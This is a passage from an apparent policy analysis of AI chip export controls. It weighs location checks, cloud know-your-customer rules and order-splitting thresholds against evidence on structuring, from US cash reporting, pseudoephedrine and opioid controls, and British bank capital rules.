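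BIS's rules currently have a gap for chips rented out inside the United States. An American provider doesn't appear to have any general duty under those rules to identify a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, though it may need a licence if it knows the work will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, a data centre in Germany can lose its supply of chips if it won't disclose its Chinese customers.

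Nvidia's limit is much looser than BIS's. The company will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit. An operator with 100,000 H100s could therefore rent 50,000 of them to Chinese companies and still buy from Nvidia, but under the November rule its supplier needs a licence once Chinese companies rent 758.

### What each tool would catch

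Location checks and cloud KYC miss different things, so a government worried about smuggling and renting would need both. The table assumes that sellers and providers carry out the checks honestly.

| Way to move | Location verification | KYC for cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the order | Rarely: many small orders in one country look like many small buyers | Only if the buyer rents, and providers compare customers |
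| Diverted chips | Often, if they cross a border and officials follow up those that don't answer | Rarely: smugglers' customers may own the chips outright |
| Renting elsewhere | No: the chips are where they should be | Yes, if the provider is covered and finds the real customer |
| Another maker's chips | No | No, if the provider is also outside the scheme |

Governments could narrow the last gap by applying KYC rules to all rented AI computing, whoever made the chips. A Malaysian cloud company would then have to identify the customers on its Huawei servers as well as those on its Nvidia ones. The rules would still not cover a company that bought Huawei chips for its own use, and location checks would work on those chips only if Huawei agreed to build them in.

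## Whether buyers split orders to stay below a threshold

A purchase threshold gives buyers a reason to split a large order into smaller ones. There appear to be no published figures on how often buyers of AI chips do this. The best record of how people respond to a reporting threshold comes from American banks, which have reported large cash transactions since the 1970s.

### Cash above $10,000

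A US bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report identifies the customer but doesn't stop the transaction, so the rule is more like a reporting requirement for chips than a licensing requirement. Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million of these reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them.

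Structuring, or splitting cash to avoid the report, is a federal crime even for someone who earned the money honestly. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, describes how the rules were changed to deal with it. In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add together the cash that a customer deposits or withdraws in one business day, at any branch. In 1992 Congress authorised the suspicious activity report, which banks must file if a transaction looks designed to avoid the routine report. If a customer deposits $15,000 in two visits on one day, the bank therefore still files the routine report, and may also file a suspicious activity report.

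Banks and other institutions filed over 575,000 reports of suspected structuring around the $10,000 threshold in the 2023 fiscal year, or one for every 36 currency transaction reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) gives a figure of about 1.3 million, but its category also includes attempts to avoid other rules, such as those on keeping records of funds transfers.

Neither number measures how common structuring is. Banks miss the customers who structure successfully, and some of those they report have done nothing wrong, such as a shop that deposits $9,000 a day because that is what it takes in. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve and other regulators told banks that a transaction near $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a Treasury under secretary considered much of the effort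 spent reporting legitimate businesses for structuring to be inefficient and unnecessary.

People split cash transactions for different reasons. Most of the law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed emphasised that criminals know about cash reports and change their behaviour to avoid them. But bank staff also described customers who seemed uncomfortable giving personal information, and who cancelled a large transaction or broke it up. In a 2021 survey that GAO cites, privacy was the third most common reason people without bank accounts gave for not having one. Some of them may have left the banking system altogether, although the survey doesn't show that cash reports were the reason. Buyers who only want privacy could likewise avoid a chip registry.

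Avoidance can also help investigators. Many officials told GAO that the reporting rule pushes criminals into behaviour that is easier to detect, such as structuring. Figures from the tax agency's criminal investigators are consistent with this. Based on FinCEN's percentages, about 10% of the investigations they opened in the 2025 fiscal year started from a suspicious activity report, and only about 1% from a currency transaction report. Suspicious activity reports cover much more than structuring, so only part of the 10% comes from people who tried to stay below the threshold. Two thirds of the new investigations, however, had a main subject who was linked to a currency transaction report, so investigators often find these reports when they look somebody up.

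Most currency transaction reports are never opened. In 2023 law enforcement agencies opened less than 3% of the reports from the previous ten years, although an estimated 91% of the agencies considered them important to their work. Similarly, most entries in a chip registry would probably never matter, and officials couldn't tell in advance which ones would.

GAO calculated from FinCEN's estimates that each report costs about $3.40 to file. Some banks thought this reasonable, while others put the cost at $10 to $81. At 21.5 million reports, the total would be about $73 million a year on the lowest figure and $1.7 billion on the highest. For a chip buyer, the cost of filing would be negligible compared with the value of the order. At the estimated price of the Colossus hardware, about $35,000 per H100-equivalent, 1,000 H100s would cost $35 million. A company that splits such an order to avoid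 a report is therefore more likely to be trying to keep something secret than to save the cost of filing.

The $10,000 threshold hasn't changed since 1972, so inflation has made it much stricter. Faster chips have the same effect on a fixed TPP threshold. If the Treasury had raised the $10,000 threshold with inflation, to about $73,000 by 2023, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in each of the last ten years GAO studied. Even a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65% of the 2023 reports. But about three quarters of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime.

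### How to measure splitting

Counting the reports of suspected structuring only tells us what banks noticed. A statistical test looks at the sizes of all transactions instead. Without a threshold, the number of chip orders should change smoothly with their size, so there might be slightly fewer orders of 950 chips than of 850. If a threshold of 1,000 leads buyers to change their orders, there will be too many orders just below it and too few somewhere above. Economists call this bunching. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the orders that the threshold is unlikely to have affected, extends the curve across the affected range, and subtracts:

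excess orders = orders observed just below the threshold − orders the curve predicts there

Suppose a government requires permission for any order of 1,000 chips or more. In this invented example, the second column gives the number of orders the curve predicts for a year, and the last two show what officials might observe.

| Chips per order | Predicted | If buyers trim their orders | If buyers split their orders |
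|---|---|---|---|
| 800–899 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 900–999 | 55 | 95 | 95 |
| 1,000–1,099 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 1,100–1,799 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 1,800–1,999 | 44 | 44 | 24 |

Trimming and splitting can both produce 95 orders just below the threshold where the curve predicts 55, so an analyst can't tell from that excess of 40 orders alone whether the rule is working. The two differ in which orders are missing above the threshold. If buyers trimmed, 40 of them wanted about 1,050 chips each and ordered about 950, so together they bought some 4,000 fewer chips. They obeyed the rule, and there was no displacement unless they got the other 4,000 elsewhere. If buyers split, 20 of them wanted about 1,900 chips each and placed two orders of about 950. They received all 38,000 chips, and nobody had to approve the purchases.

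The test also can't show which buyers split their orders. Of the 95 orders in the band, 55 would have been there anyway, so if officials investigated all 95, most of the investigations would involve innocent buyers. The test probably understates splitting too, because it counts only the pieces that are close to the threshold.

Chips are also sold in fixed quantities, so orders can bunch at certain sizes even without a rule. For example, Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so thirteen racks hold 936 chips and fourteen hold 1,008. A cluster of orders for 936 chips would suggest that buyers were avoiding the threshold only if such orders were more common than before the rule, or more common than in countries without one.

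A bigger problem is that the test needs data on orders below the threshold, which a rule requiring reports only above it doesn't provide. Banks, for example, don't routinely report $9,000 deposits to FinCEN. GAO's figures on structuring are based on what banks suspected, and GAO doesn't give an estimate based on bunching. A government that wants to know whether its permission threshold causes splitting would have to record smaller chip orders too, even if it approved them automatically.

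### Nvidia's 49% limit

The nearest case in computing is a limit Nvidia reportedly set on cloud companies' business with Chinese customers, which applies to their share of sales instead of the size of an order. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Nvidia's sales staff passed on the instruction without a written notice, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it when AFP asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

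Nvidia's limit reportedly applies worldwide, but only to new contracts, and data center operators have to track the share of their business that comes from Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* dates the limit to the summer, before BIS issued its November rule.

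An operator can meet the supplier's limit without hiding anything. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and rents 6,000 of them to Chinese companies. If its contracts allow, it could move 1,100 of those 6,000 to non-Chinese customers. Or it could buy about 2,250 more chips and rent them all to non-Chinese companies. Its Chinese customers would then keep all 6,000 chips, and Nvidia would sell more chips.

Structuring would require concealment, for instance recording a Chinese-owned tenant as Singaporean in the operator's books. If many operators had Chinese shares of 48% or 49%, that would be bunching but not evidence of cheating, because an operator that obeys the limit and wants as much business as possible would end up there too. Telling compliant operators from cheating ones requires checking who owns the tenants. Some operators may be tempted to cheat. A Singapore-based cloud provider told reporters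 that it had become difficult to find enough international customers outside America, and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business".

It also isn't clear what the 49% is a share of. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue, while the other reports refer to services. An operator that rents 49% of its chips to Chinese customers and charges them 20% more than everyone else gets about 54% of its revenue from them. It would comply if the limit applies to services, measured by chips rented, but not if it applies to revenue.

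BIS's test, which is whether a Chinese company rents more than half of a data centre, looks similar, but an operator could satisfy Nvidia and still fail BIS's test. If the operator has two data centres of equal size and one Chinese tenant renting 49% of its total capacity, that tenant could occupy 98% of one building. The much lower threshold in the November rule would also apply to that building.

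### Why chips may be harder to split than cash, or easier

People can split cold medicine purchases among pharmacies, or cash transactions among many financial institutions (about 335,000 institutions and other filers submit reports to FinCEN). But a buyer of leading AI chips has only a few makers to choose from. Even if the buyer orders from several server makers, the chips may all come from Nvidia, although Nvidia can add up the orders only if the server makers share their customers' names.

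Chips are also difficult to use in small, separate lots, and combining them is harder than combining bank deposits, which can be moved into one account in minutes. To assemble 100,000 chips through orders of fewer than 1,000, a buyer would need more than 100 orders, and would then need space and roughly 130 megawatts of power to run the chips together. An inspector who visited the site would see the whole cluster, regardless of how many orders the buyer had placed.

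Heim, Fist and colleagues estimated that a customer renting computing would have to spread a training run over more than ten providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold. They thought that even finding that many with enough capacity would be very difficult. If the threshold stays the same, the number of providers needed rises in proportion to the size of the training run. A developer whose run is only slightly above the threshold would need far fewer, so splitting is hardest for the largest projects.

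Chip purchases are easier to split than cash transactions because the buyers are companies, which can have any number of subsidiaries, while a person has only one identity to show a bank. Banks add up a customer's cash over a single day, but the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance covers a year and the November rule's total never resets. Spreading a chip order over several months would therefore gain a buyer little under either rule. Rules like these are much more vulnerable to buyers who pose as several unrelated customers.

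In their know-your-customer proposal, Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to be responsible for noticing when one entity poses as several customers. They thought that providers probably do some of this already to enforce their terms of service. This is harder when ownership is secret. The United States recently set out to collect the names of companies' real owners, but according to GAO, an expanded exemption now covers more than 99% of the entities that had to report them. Sellers will therefore often have to find out for themselves whether two American companies have the same owner.

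Buyers could also split an order across several resellers. Nvidia has reportedly cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half this year, which should leave fewer resellers to use. The cut might also push some buyers towards diverted chips.

Proposals for thresholds tend to overlook that sellers can add up a buyer's small orders only if they identify the buyer each time. Otherwise, a seller can't know that three orders of 400 chips belong together. Banks face the same problem with cash. One large bank told GAO that it starts collecting details of the person at the counter at $500, because of how it reads the rules on adding up transactions, while three others don't collect them below $10,000. If chip sellers followed the stricter bank, buyers well below the threshold would also face identity checks and would avoid only the application.

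Sellers could also share information about their customers with each other, as Egan and Heim and others recommend for cloud providers. American banks are already allowed to do this when they suspect money laundering or terrorism, and more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so. But only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or 1.4%, mentioned such sharing. Banks may share more often than they mention, but the figure suggests that allowing cloud companies to share information would achieve little unless somebody also required them to.

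### Detecting work split between clouds

Heim, Fist and colleagues considered it fairly easy for a provider to detect a training run that a customer has spread over the provider's own data centres, but much harder to detect one spread over several providers.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. They propose that providers report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names. Whoever receives the reports can then add up each customer's computation across all providers and over time. Splitting a job doesn't reduce the computation it needs, so the total would still exceed the threshold. They would send doubtful cases to an inspector because they think missing a training run is worse than conducting an unnecessary inspection.

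Seferis and Fist's conclusion assumes that fewer than ten providers will be capable of hosting frontier training, and that each will know its customers and report their large jobs. The number of providers may matter more than they suggest, because a cloud that hosts only a tenth of a project can be much smaller than one that hosts all of it. They acknowledge that the reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate.

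They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They count it as a success if splitting the work stretches secret training to three years or more, because the rest of the field will have moved on by then. They don't claim to make such training impossible. A delay is less reassuring if the worry is a particular capability that would still be dangerous when it arrived late.

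Seferis and Fist support all this by reasoning through the possible cases and haven't tested the system on real cloud data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the system depends on every provider recognising training on its own machines. If a customer can disguise the work from even some providers, the total will be too low.

Researchers also disagree about how much training on scattered small clusters could weaken monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

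## What happened when medicines and drug ingredients were logged or capped

Pseudoephedrine is a better case than cash for studying how people react when a control gets stricter, because the rule requiring American banks to report large cash transactions has changed little in fifty years. The drug is a decongestant in ordinary cold medicines and is also used to make methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant. Since the late 1980s, American authorities have regulated its distributors, limited how much each customer may buy, made shops log their sales, linked the logs electronically and, in two states, required a prescription. Governments have proposed a similar range of controls for AI chips.

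Most people who buy the medicine have a cold, but a few want to make methamphetamine or sell the medicine to someone who does. A pharmacist can't easily tell the two groups apart.

Many evaluations measure the effect of these controls by the number of methamphetamine labs that police find. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) uses police reports to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). These reports include dump sites and abandoned equipment as well as working labs. The counts can rise because there are more labs or because police have become better at finding them.

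### Purchase limits and logbooks

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted shop sales of pseudoephedrine. They limited the amount each customer could buy, and most also required buyers to show identification. In 2006, a federal law extended purchase limits and logbooks to the whole country. Police reported 24,155 methamphetamine labs in 2004 and 6,951 in 2007, a fall of 71%.

The laws probably caused only part of the fall in the number of labs. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that introduced their laws at different times, allowing for each state's own trend. It estimates that the laws reduced the number of labs by 36%, about half the raw fall. Small labs closed more often than large ones, so American production fell less, by about 25%.

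Dobkin and colleagues found no sign that people used less methamphetamine. The purity-adjusted price did not rise. Employees and hospital patients tested positive about as often as before, and the police made about as many drug arrests. The researchers infer that users got methamphetamine made outside their state. Imports from Mexico grew at around the same time, according to the DEA, which supports this inference. If Dobkin and colleagues are right, displacement was close to 100%.

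I think the data are too weak to show that. According to a DEA estimate that GAO cites, Mexican trafficking organisations produce about 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans consume. If their share was similar in 2005, everyone else supplied about 20%, and a 25% cut in that part would have reduced the total by only 5%. Workplace and hospital tests could easily miss a 5% fall, so they can't show whether anybody replaced the lost production. They do rule out a large fall in use.

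Closing the labs was worthwhile in itself, because they explode and leave toxic waste. Police reported that labs affected over 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011. A control can therefore do some good even if it doesn't reduce the total supply.

The number of labs then rose again, to 15,314 in 2010. Officials told GAO there were two main reasons: producers had adopted a smaller-scale technique that needed less pseudoephedrine, and groups of people were each buying the legal maximum and pooling it, a form of structuring that American police call smurfing. The new technique weakened the purchase limits much as better training methods weaken a fixed limit on chips.

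Earlier federal rules had a different problem, which was that they covered only some products. A 1988 law regulated pseudoephedrine in bulk but not in finished medicines. Later laws covered many of those medicines but exempted some kinds of packaging. Each time, according to Dobkin and colleagues, methamphetamine producers switched to whatever remained unregulated. Chip rules have had similar gaps, such as one that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy.

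### Linking the logbooks

A shop's paper logbook doesn't show what a customer has bought at other shops. Several states therefore introduced electronic systems that add up each person's purchases across shops and block any sale that would exceed the limit. The medicine's manufacturers pay for the main system, which covered 11 states in 2011. That year it allowed about 15.5 million purchases and blocked about 435,000.

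The table gives the number of labs in six states: the three that had used tracking the longest; Oregon and Mississippi, which introduced prescription requirements; and Washington, which borders Oregon.

| State | Control | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Tracking from June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | Tracking from 2006 | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
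| Tennessee | Tracking from 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Oregon | Prescription from July 2006 | 632 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington | Tracking from October 2011 | 962 | 240 | 46 | 33 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from July 2010 | 561 | 182 | 937 | 321 |
| Whole country | | 24,155 | 6,951 | 15,314 | 13,530 |

The 2011 figures are probably too low. The DEA pays to clean up labs that local police report to it, but it had no money for this between February and October of that year, so the police had less reason to report labs.

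The number of labs in the three tracking states combined more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2010, while it rose by 84% in the rest of the country. This doesn't show that tracking attracted labs, since states with a growing problem were probably more likely to adopt it, and tracking helped some police forces find labs they would otherwise have missed. But it is hard to see how the numbers could have risen this much if tracking had been an effective barrier. Later figures from Tennessee also show little sign that tracking reduced the number of labs. Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production* gives the state's own count, which differs from the DEA's, as 1,811 in 2012 and 1,485 in the first ten months of 2013, almost the same monthly rate.

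GAO blames much of this on smurfing, in which a group gets around the limit on purchases per identity by using many identities. In one Tennessee case, at least eight people used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system blocked only one purchase. Smurfing was profitable because a box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100.

Blocking sales also left the police with less information. Indiana and Tennessee had earlier used systems that recorded purchases over the limit, which officers could then investigate. After the states switched to a system that blocked those purchases, hardly anyone exceeded the limit, and officers told GAO that suspects had become harder to identify. A chip registry that automatically refuses orders above a threshold could have the same effect. If officials mainly want to know who is trying to assemble a large cluster, it may be better to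 accept the order and investigate it before delivery.

The records were still useful after an arrest. Officers in Iowa used them to estimate how much pseudoephedrine a suspect had bought and to find which shops might have video of the purchases. Investigators seem to use cash reports in much the same way.

### Requiring a prescription

Oregon made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010. The number of methamphetamine labs fell in both states, but it's much less clear how much of the fall was due to the prescription rules.

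Oregon's lab count fell from 632 in 2004 to 232 in 2005, before the prescription rule existed. From 2005 to 2011 it fell by 95%, but counts also fell by 94% in Washington, where people could still buy the medicine without a prescription, and by more than 75% in the other neighbouring states. After adjusting for region, population, distance from Mexico and other factors, GAO estimates that the rule was associated with a fall of over 90% in Oregon's lab rate. But GAO acknowledges that two earlier studies found no significant effect, and attributes the difference to the choice of model and to when each team extracted its data. Because the estimate depends so much on these choices, it shouldn't carry much weight.

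The estimated effect of Mississippi's prescription rule depends on which neighbouring states are used for comparison. Mississippi's lab count fell by 67% between 2009 and 2011, while the combined count in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana fell from 1,507 to 671. If Mississippi had followed those three states, it would have had about 430 labs in 2011. It had 321, about 25% fewer. Adding Tennessee, where labs became much more common, brings the neighbours' combined count to 3,001 in 2009 and 2,997 in 2011, so the whole 67% fall would be attributed to the rule. Neither comparison isolates the rule's effect, because the DEA's lack of money probably affected reporting and Arkansas tightened its own rules in 2011.

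Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker went beyond such simple comparisons by comparing Mississippi with a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. They also found that the law reduced the number of small labs, but they found no effect on the price of methamphetamine. They suggest that production may have moved out of the state.

The effect on legal sales is much easier to see. Mississippi's shops and pharmacies, excluding Walmart, sold about 749,000 units of pseudoephedrine medicines in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011. Some buyers went to neighbouring Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee instead, where people with Mississippi identification made over 172,000 purchases between mid-2010 and July 2012. Mississippi's sales had fallen by about 558,000 units a year, or 1.1 million over two years, so these purchases would replace about 15% of the loss.

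That figure is only a rough displacement rate. Some Mississippians had presumably always shopped across the border, which would make the true rate lower. The true rate could also be higher, because Alabama's records began only in 2011 and Tennessee's in 2012, Arkansas used a separate system, and buyers with false papers would appear under another state. Even so, most of the lost sales probably did not move to neighboring states.

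Buyers also did not switch to the obvious substitute, cold medicines containing another decongestant, phenylephrine. These remained on open sale, but their sales in Mississippi fell by 4% between 2009 and 2011. Some former customers may have found the alternative ineffective or gone without, and manufacturers had recalled several phenylephrine products. GAO also says that many of the lost sales may not have been to people with colds.

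The remaining drug makers were harder to discourage. Whenever Oregon's police could trace the pseudoephedrine in a lab, it had come from a neighbouring state. But by 2011 Oregon had only 11 reported labs, and several of those were probably just old equipment or waste. That nearly all the remaining offenders had found a way around the rule is therefore very weak evidence of how many people it had stopped. It would be easy to misread chip smuggling cases in the same way, because each is by definition a case in which the controls failed.

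### Cutting off the suppliers

Action against wholesalers had much larger effects. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients American methamphetamine producers used. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the effects in *The War on Drugs*, mainly with data from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. If the price peaked when purity was lowest, a gram of the pure drug cost more than 13 times as much as before. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%.

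The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests took longer, but were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. In between, buyers paid the old price for a weaker product, so anyone tracking only the price would have concluded too early that the shortage was over. A shortage of chips could be misread in the same way if sellers kept the hourly rent constant but supplied slower chips.

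Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the initial success to the small number of suppliers. A Mexican case from 2007 fits that explanation. Mexico closed a company that prosecutors accused of illegally importing pseudoephedrine on a large scale, and voluntary admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 48% in Texas and 56% in Mexico. In 2008 Mexico adopted a formally much stricter measure, banning nearly all uses of pseudoephedrine, but the most important supplier was already gone, and admissions fell by only 15% in Mexico and did not change in Texas.

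These Mexican figures come from twelve studies of ingredient controls led by James Cunningham (no relation to the Mississippi study). *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews all twelve. Several American controls on wholesalers in the 1990s preceded large falls in use and harm, while the four federal rules on retail sales had little or no effect on either. Giommoni finds the results for the 1990s convincing, partly because other researchers have confirmed them. He has more doubts about the Mexican results, because the studies sometimes give different dates for the same intervention and Mexico introduced so many measures within three years that their effects are hard to separate.

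How long the Mexican measures worked is also disputed. Giommoni reports effects lasting up to eight years. But according to the Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States*, American methamphetamine prices peaked in 2007 and fell significantly over the next two years, while purity rose. Mexican producers had adapted, in part by making the drug without pseudoephedrine, though this version was less potent at first.

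According to *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*, cheap and highly potent Mexican methamphetamine spread across North America during the 2010s and replaced the domestic product. American ingredient controls don't fully explain this shift, since large producers have lower costs anyway. But the controls burdened small labs most, which probably helped their larger competitors.

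There are signs of this in other countries too. After Canada tightened its rules in 2003 and 2004, hospital admissions linked to methamphetamine rose by about 20%, and Cunningham's team suggested that larger and more sophisticated groups had replaced small producers. Giommoni finds the Canadian evidence inconsistent. In the Czech Republic, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market and Public Health Indicators* found that organised crime became more involved after ingredient controls began, but poisonings did not clearly fall. If chip controls had the same effect, a few professional smugglers would replace many small, careless resellers. Officials would then find fewer cases, and could wrongly conclude that smuggling had fallen.

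### Determined buyers and casual ones

Governments have restricted other medicines too, and buyers reacted in very different ways. One of the clearest examples of a move to something worse came after August 2010, when the maker of OxyContin, a strong prescription painkiller, replaced the original pills with a version that was harder to misuse. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths then rose faster in states where many people had misused OxyContin than in states where few had. The increase roughly offset any lives saved by the new pills, so they found no overall fall in overdose deaths.

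The main doubt is whether those states would have had more heroin deaths anyway, for instance because they were losing other sources of painkillers. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments and the release of an abuse deterrent OxyContin formulation* found that overdose patterns in West Virginia began to change more than a year after the new pills arrived, closer to when total shipments of prescription painkillers began to fall. This timing suggests that the overall fall in supply, rather than the new pills, caused the change. That would still be displacement, because users would have turned to illegal drugs as legal ones became scarcer.

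In October 2014 the DEA placed products containing hydrocodone, another opioid painkiller, in a stricter legal category, which made prescriptions harder to renew. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids on buying through online illicit marketplaces* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) covers 31 large illegal online markets from October 2013 to July 2016. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by American sellers on these markets, compared with about 6.7% if the earlier trend had continued. Sales of other prescription drugs did not rise in the same way, nor did sales of prescription opioids in other countries. Buyers also moved towards stronger drugs, including fentanyl.

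The comparison with other drugs and countries makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after count, but Martin and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes. They also measured the opioids' share of online sales without comparing the size of those sales with the fall in legal prescriptions, so their results are consistent with a displacement rate of either one or fifty per cent.

British buyers of paracetamol, a common painkiller that is poisonous in large amounts, behaved differently. In September 1998 the UK reduced the size of the packs that shops and pharmacies could sell without a prescription. The rule required no register or identity check, and anyone who planned ahead could have got around it. Even so, Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013) estimate in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol* that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales were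 43% lower than expected from the earlier trend, or 765 fewer over about 11 years. Deaths from other poisons did not rise to offset the drop.

Hawton and colleagues had no similar country without the rule for comparison, and a prediction based on an old trend becomes less reliable each year. The number of patients put forward for a liver transplant also fell significantly while the number of transplants did not, and the reason is unclear. But the most likely explanation for the fall in deaths is that many overdoses are impulsive, and a small obstacle can prevent one if the impulse passes.

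Australia made low-strength codeine, an opioid painkiller, available only on prescription in February 2018. *Codeine use and harms in Australia* (Cairns, Schaffer and colleagues, 2020) examined sales and calls to a poisons centre before and after the change. Calls about codeine poisoning fell by about half, with no matching rise in calls about stronger codeine or other opioids. Such calls cover only some poisonings, and the follow-up was short. People dependent on codeine may also have switched to something that would not lead to a call. Most customers, however, had an ordinary headache or backache and could take another painkiller or see a doctor.

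| Restricted product | Typical buyer affected | Nearest substitute | Move to another supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine | Drug makers, and people with colds | The same medicine bought by others or in the next state | Common among drug makers, small among others |
| OxyContin | People misusing it, many of them dependent | Heroin | Large |
| Hydrocodone | Patients, and people dependent on it | Other opioids online | Clear, but of unknown size |
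| Paracetamol | People in a sudden crisis | Other medicines | None found |
| Codeine | Mostly people with ordinary pain | Other painkillers, or a prescription | None found |

Buyers seem to move when they badly want the product, when a substitute does the same job and when someone is already set up to supply it. These conditions are hard to separate in the five cases because they mostly occur together. People dependent on OxyContin had a strong need, and dealers were already selling heroin. Paracetamol is the most informative case, because people could easily have found other supplies but didn't use them. This suggests the buyer's determination matters most.

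### How a company buying thousands of chips compares

A company that orders thousands of AI chips doesn't buy on impulse. An order of 5,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $175 million, and the buyer also has to arrange a building and power months ahead, so a small obstacle won't make it give up the project. We can therefore infer almost nothing about chips from the paracetamol result, and a government that refuses such a company a licence should expect it to try to buy the chips elsewhere.

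But a company that is determined to get chips may not mind having its purchases recorded. Most people with a cold put up with showing identification and having their purchase logged, and American shops made millions of such sales a year, though there are no good figures on how many customers the logbooks put off. A cloud company with a legitimate project is more like these customers than like an illegal drug maker. A cap or a ban gives it a much stronger reason than a log does to move to a less monitored supplier.

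Rented Nvidia chips do the same work as purchased ones, so a company that can rent them abroad has a better alternative than most of the people in these studies had. Huawei chips are not as close a substitute.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on supply. Someone with little training can make methamphetamine at home, and producers recovered within 18 months of the 1995 shutdown of two ingredient suppliers. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and a new one takes years to build. Diverted chips come from those factories too, so smugglers can only redistribute the supply. A control on chip makers should therefore hold for longer than the 1995 shutdown did. The exception is Huawei, which could in time become an alternative source of chips, as Mexican producers did for methamphetamine.

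A few months is too short a time to judge a chip control. In the summer of 1995, after the shutdown, the market was in collapse, but by the end of 1996 it was nearly back to normal. Chips take longer to make and stay in use for years, so an evaluation of BIS's November 2026 rule probably needs much longer than 18 months.

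## What happened when one jurisdiction regulated and others did not

When Mississippi made a cold medicine prescription-only, some of its residents bought it in Alabama. Buyers can do this whenever a rule stops at a border or covers only some sellers. Controls on AI chips have such gaps too. For instance, the US rule of November 2026 doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

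Researchers have studied partial rules like these in banking, firearms, bitcoin mining and trade with Russia. Only the banking study gives a displacement rate.

### Lending in Britain

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money. Regulators set a minimum amount of capital so that the bank can absorb losses. Raising capital is expensive, so a bank with a higher requirement tends to lend less.

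In the 1990s and 2000s, Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate capital requirement for each bank, between 8% and 23% of its risk-weighted assets, and changed it from time to time. It could not do this for the British branches of foreign banks, whose home regulators typically required 8%. Lenders under different rules therefore competed for the same British customers.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches from 1998 to 2007. They compared each branch with a reference group of regulated banks, weighted towards those that lent to the same industries. When the regulator raised requirements and this cut the regulated banks' lending by 1%, the branches increased theirs by about 3%.

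The two percentages apply to very different amounts of money. The 104 regulated banks lent an average of about £9.5 billion each, or about £988 billion in total, so a 1% cut came to £9.9 billion. The 173 branches lent an average of £630 million each, or about £109 billion in total, so a 3% rise came to £3.3 billion.

displacement rate = £3.3 billion ÷ £9.9 billion ≈ 33%

Aiyar and colleagues give 32.9%, and rounding probably explains the difference. The 3% is an average of six estimates ranging from 2.74% to 3.27%, which correspond to displacement rates of 30% to 36%. Each estimate also has statistical uncertainty, so the true range is wider.

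This result is unusually good evidence that the control caused the move, because the regulator based its decisions mostly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, not on the state of its loans. Aiyar and colleagues also found no link between how many bad loans a bank had and whether its requirements changed.

The true rate is probably higher than a third, because the study leaves out borrowers who went to lenders abroad or issued bonds. The size of the original fall in lending is less certain, because the study measures how a bank reacts when its own requirement rises. If every regulated bank had faced the same increase, none would have been at a disadvantage to the others, and they might have cut lending less. Aiyar and colleagues also warn against treating their figure as definitive for other countries or later years.

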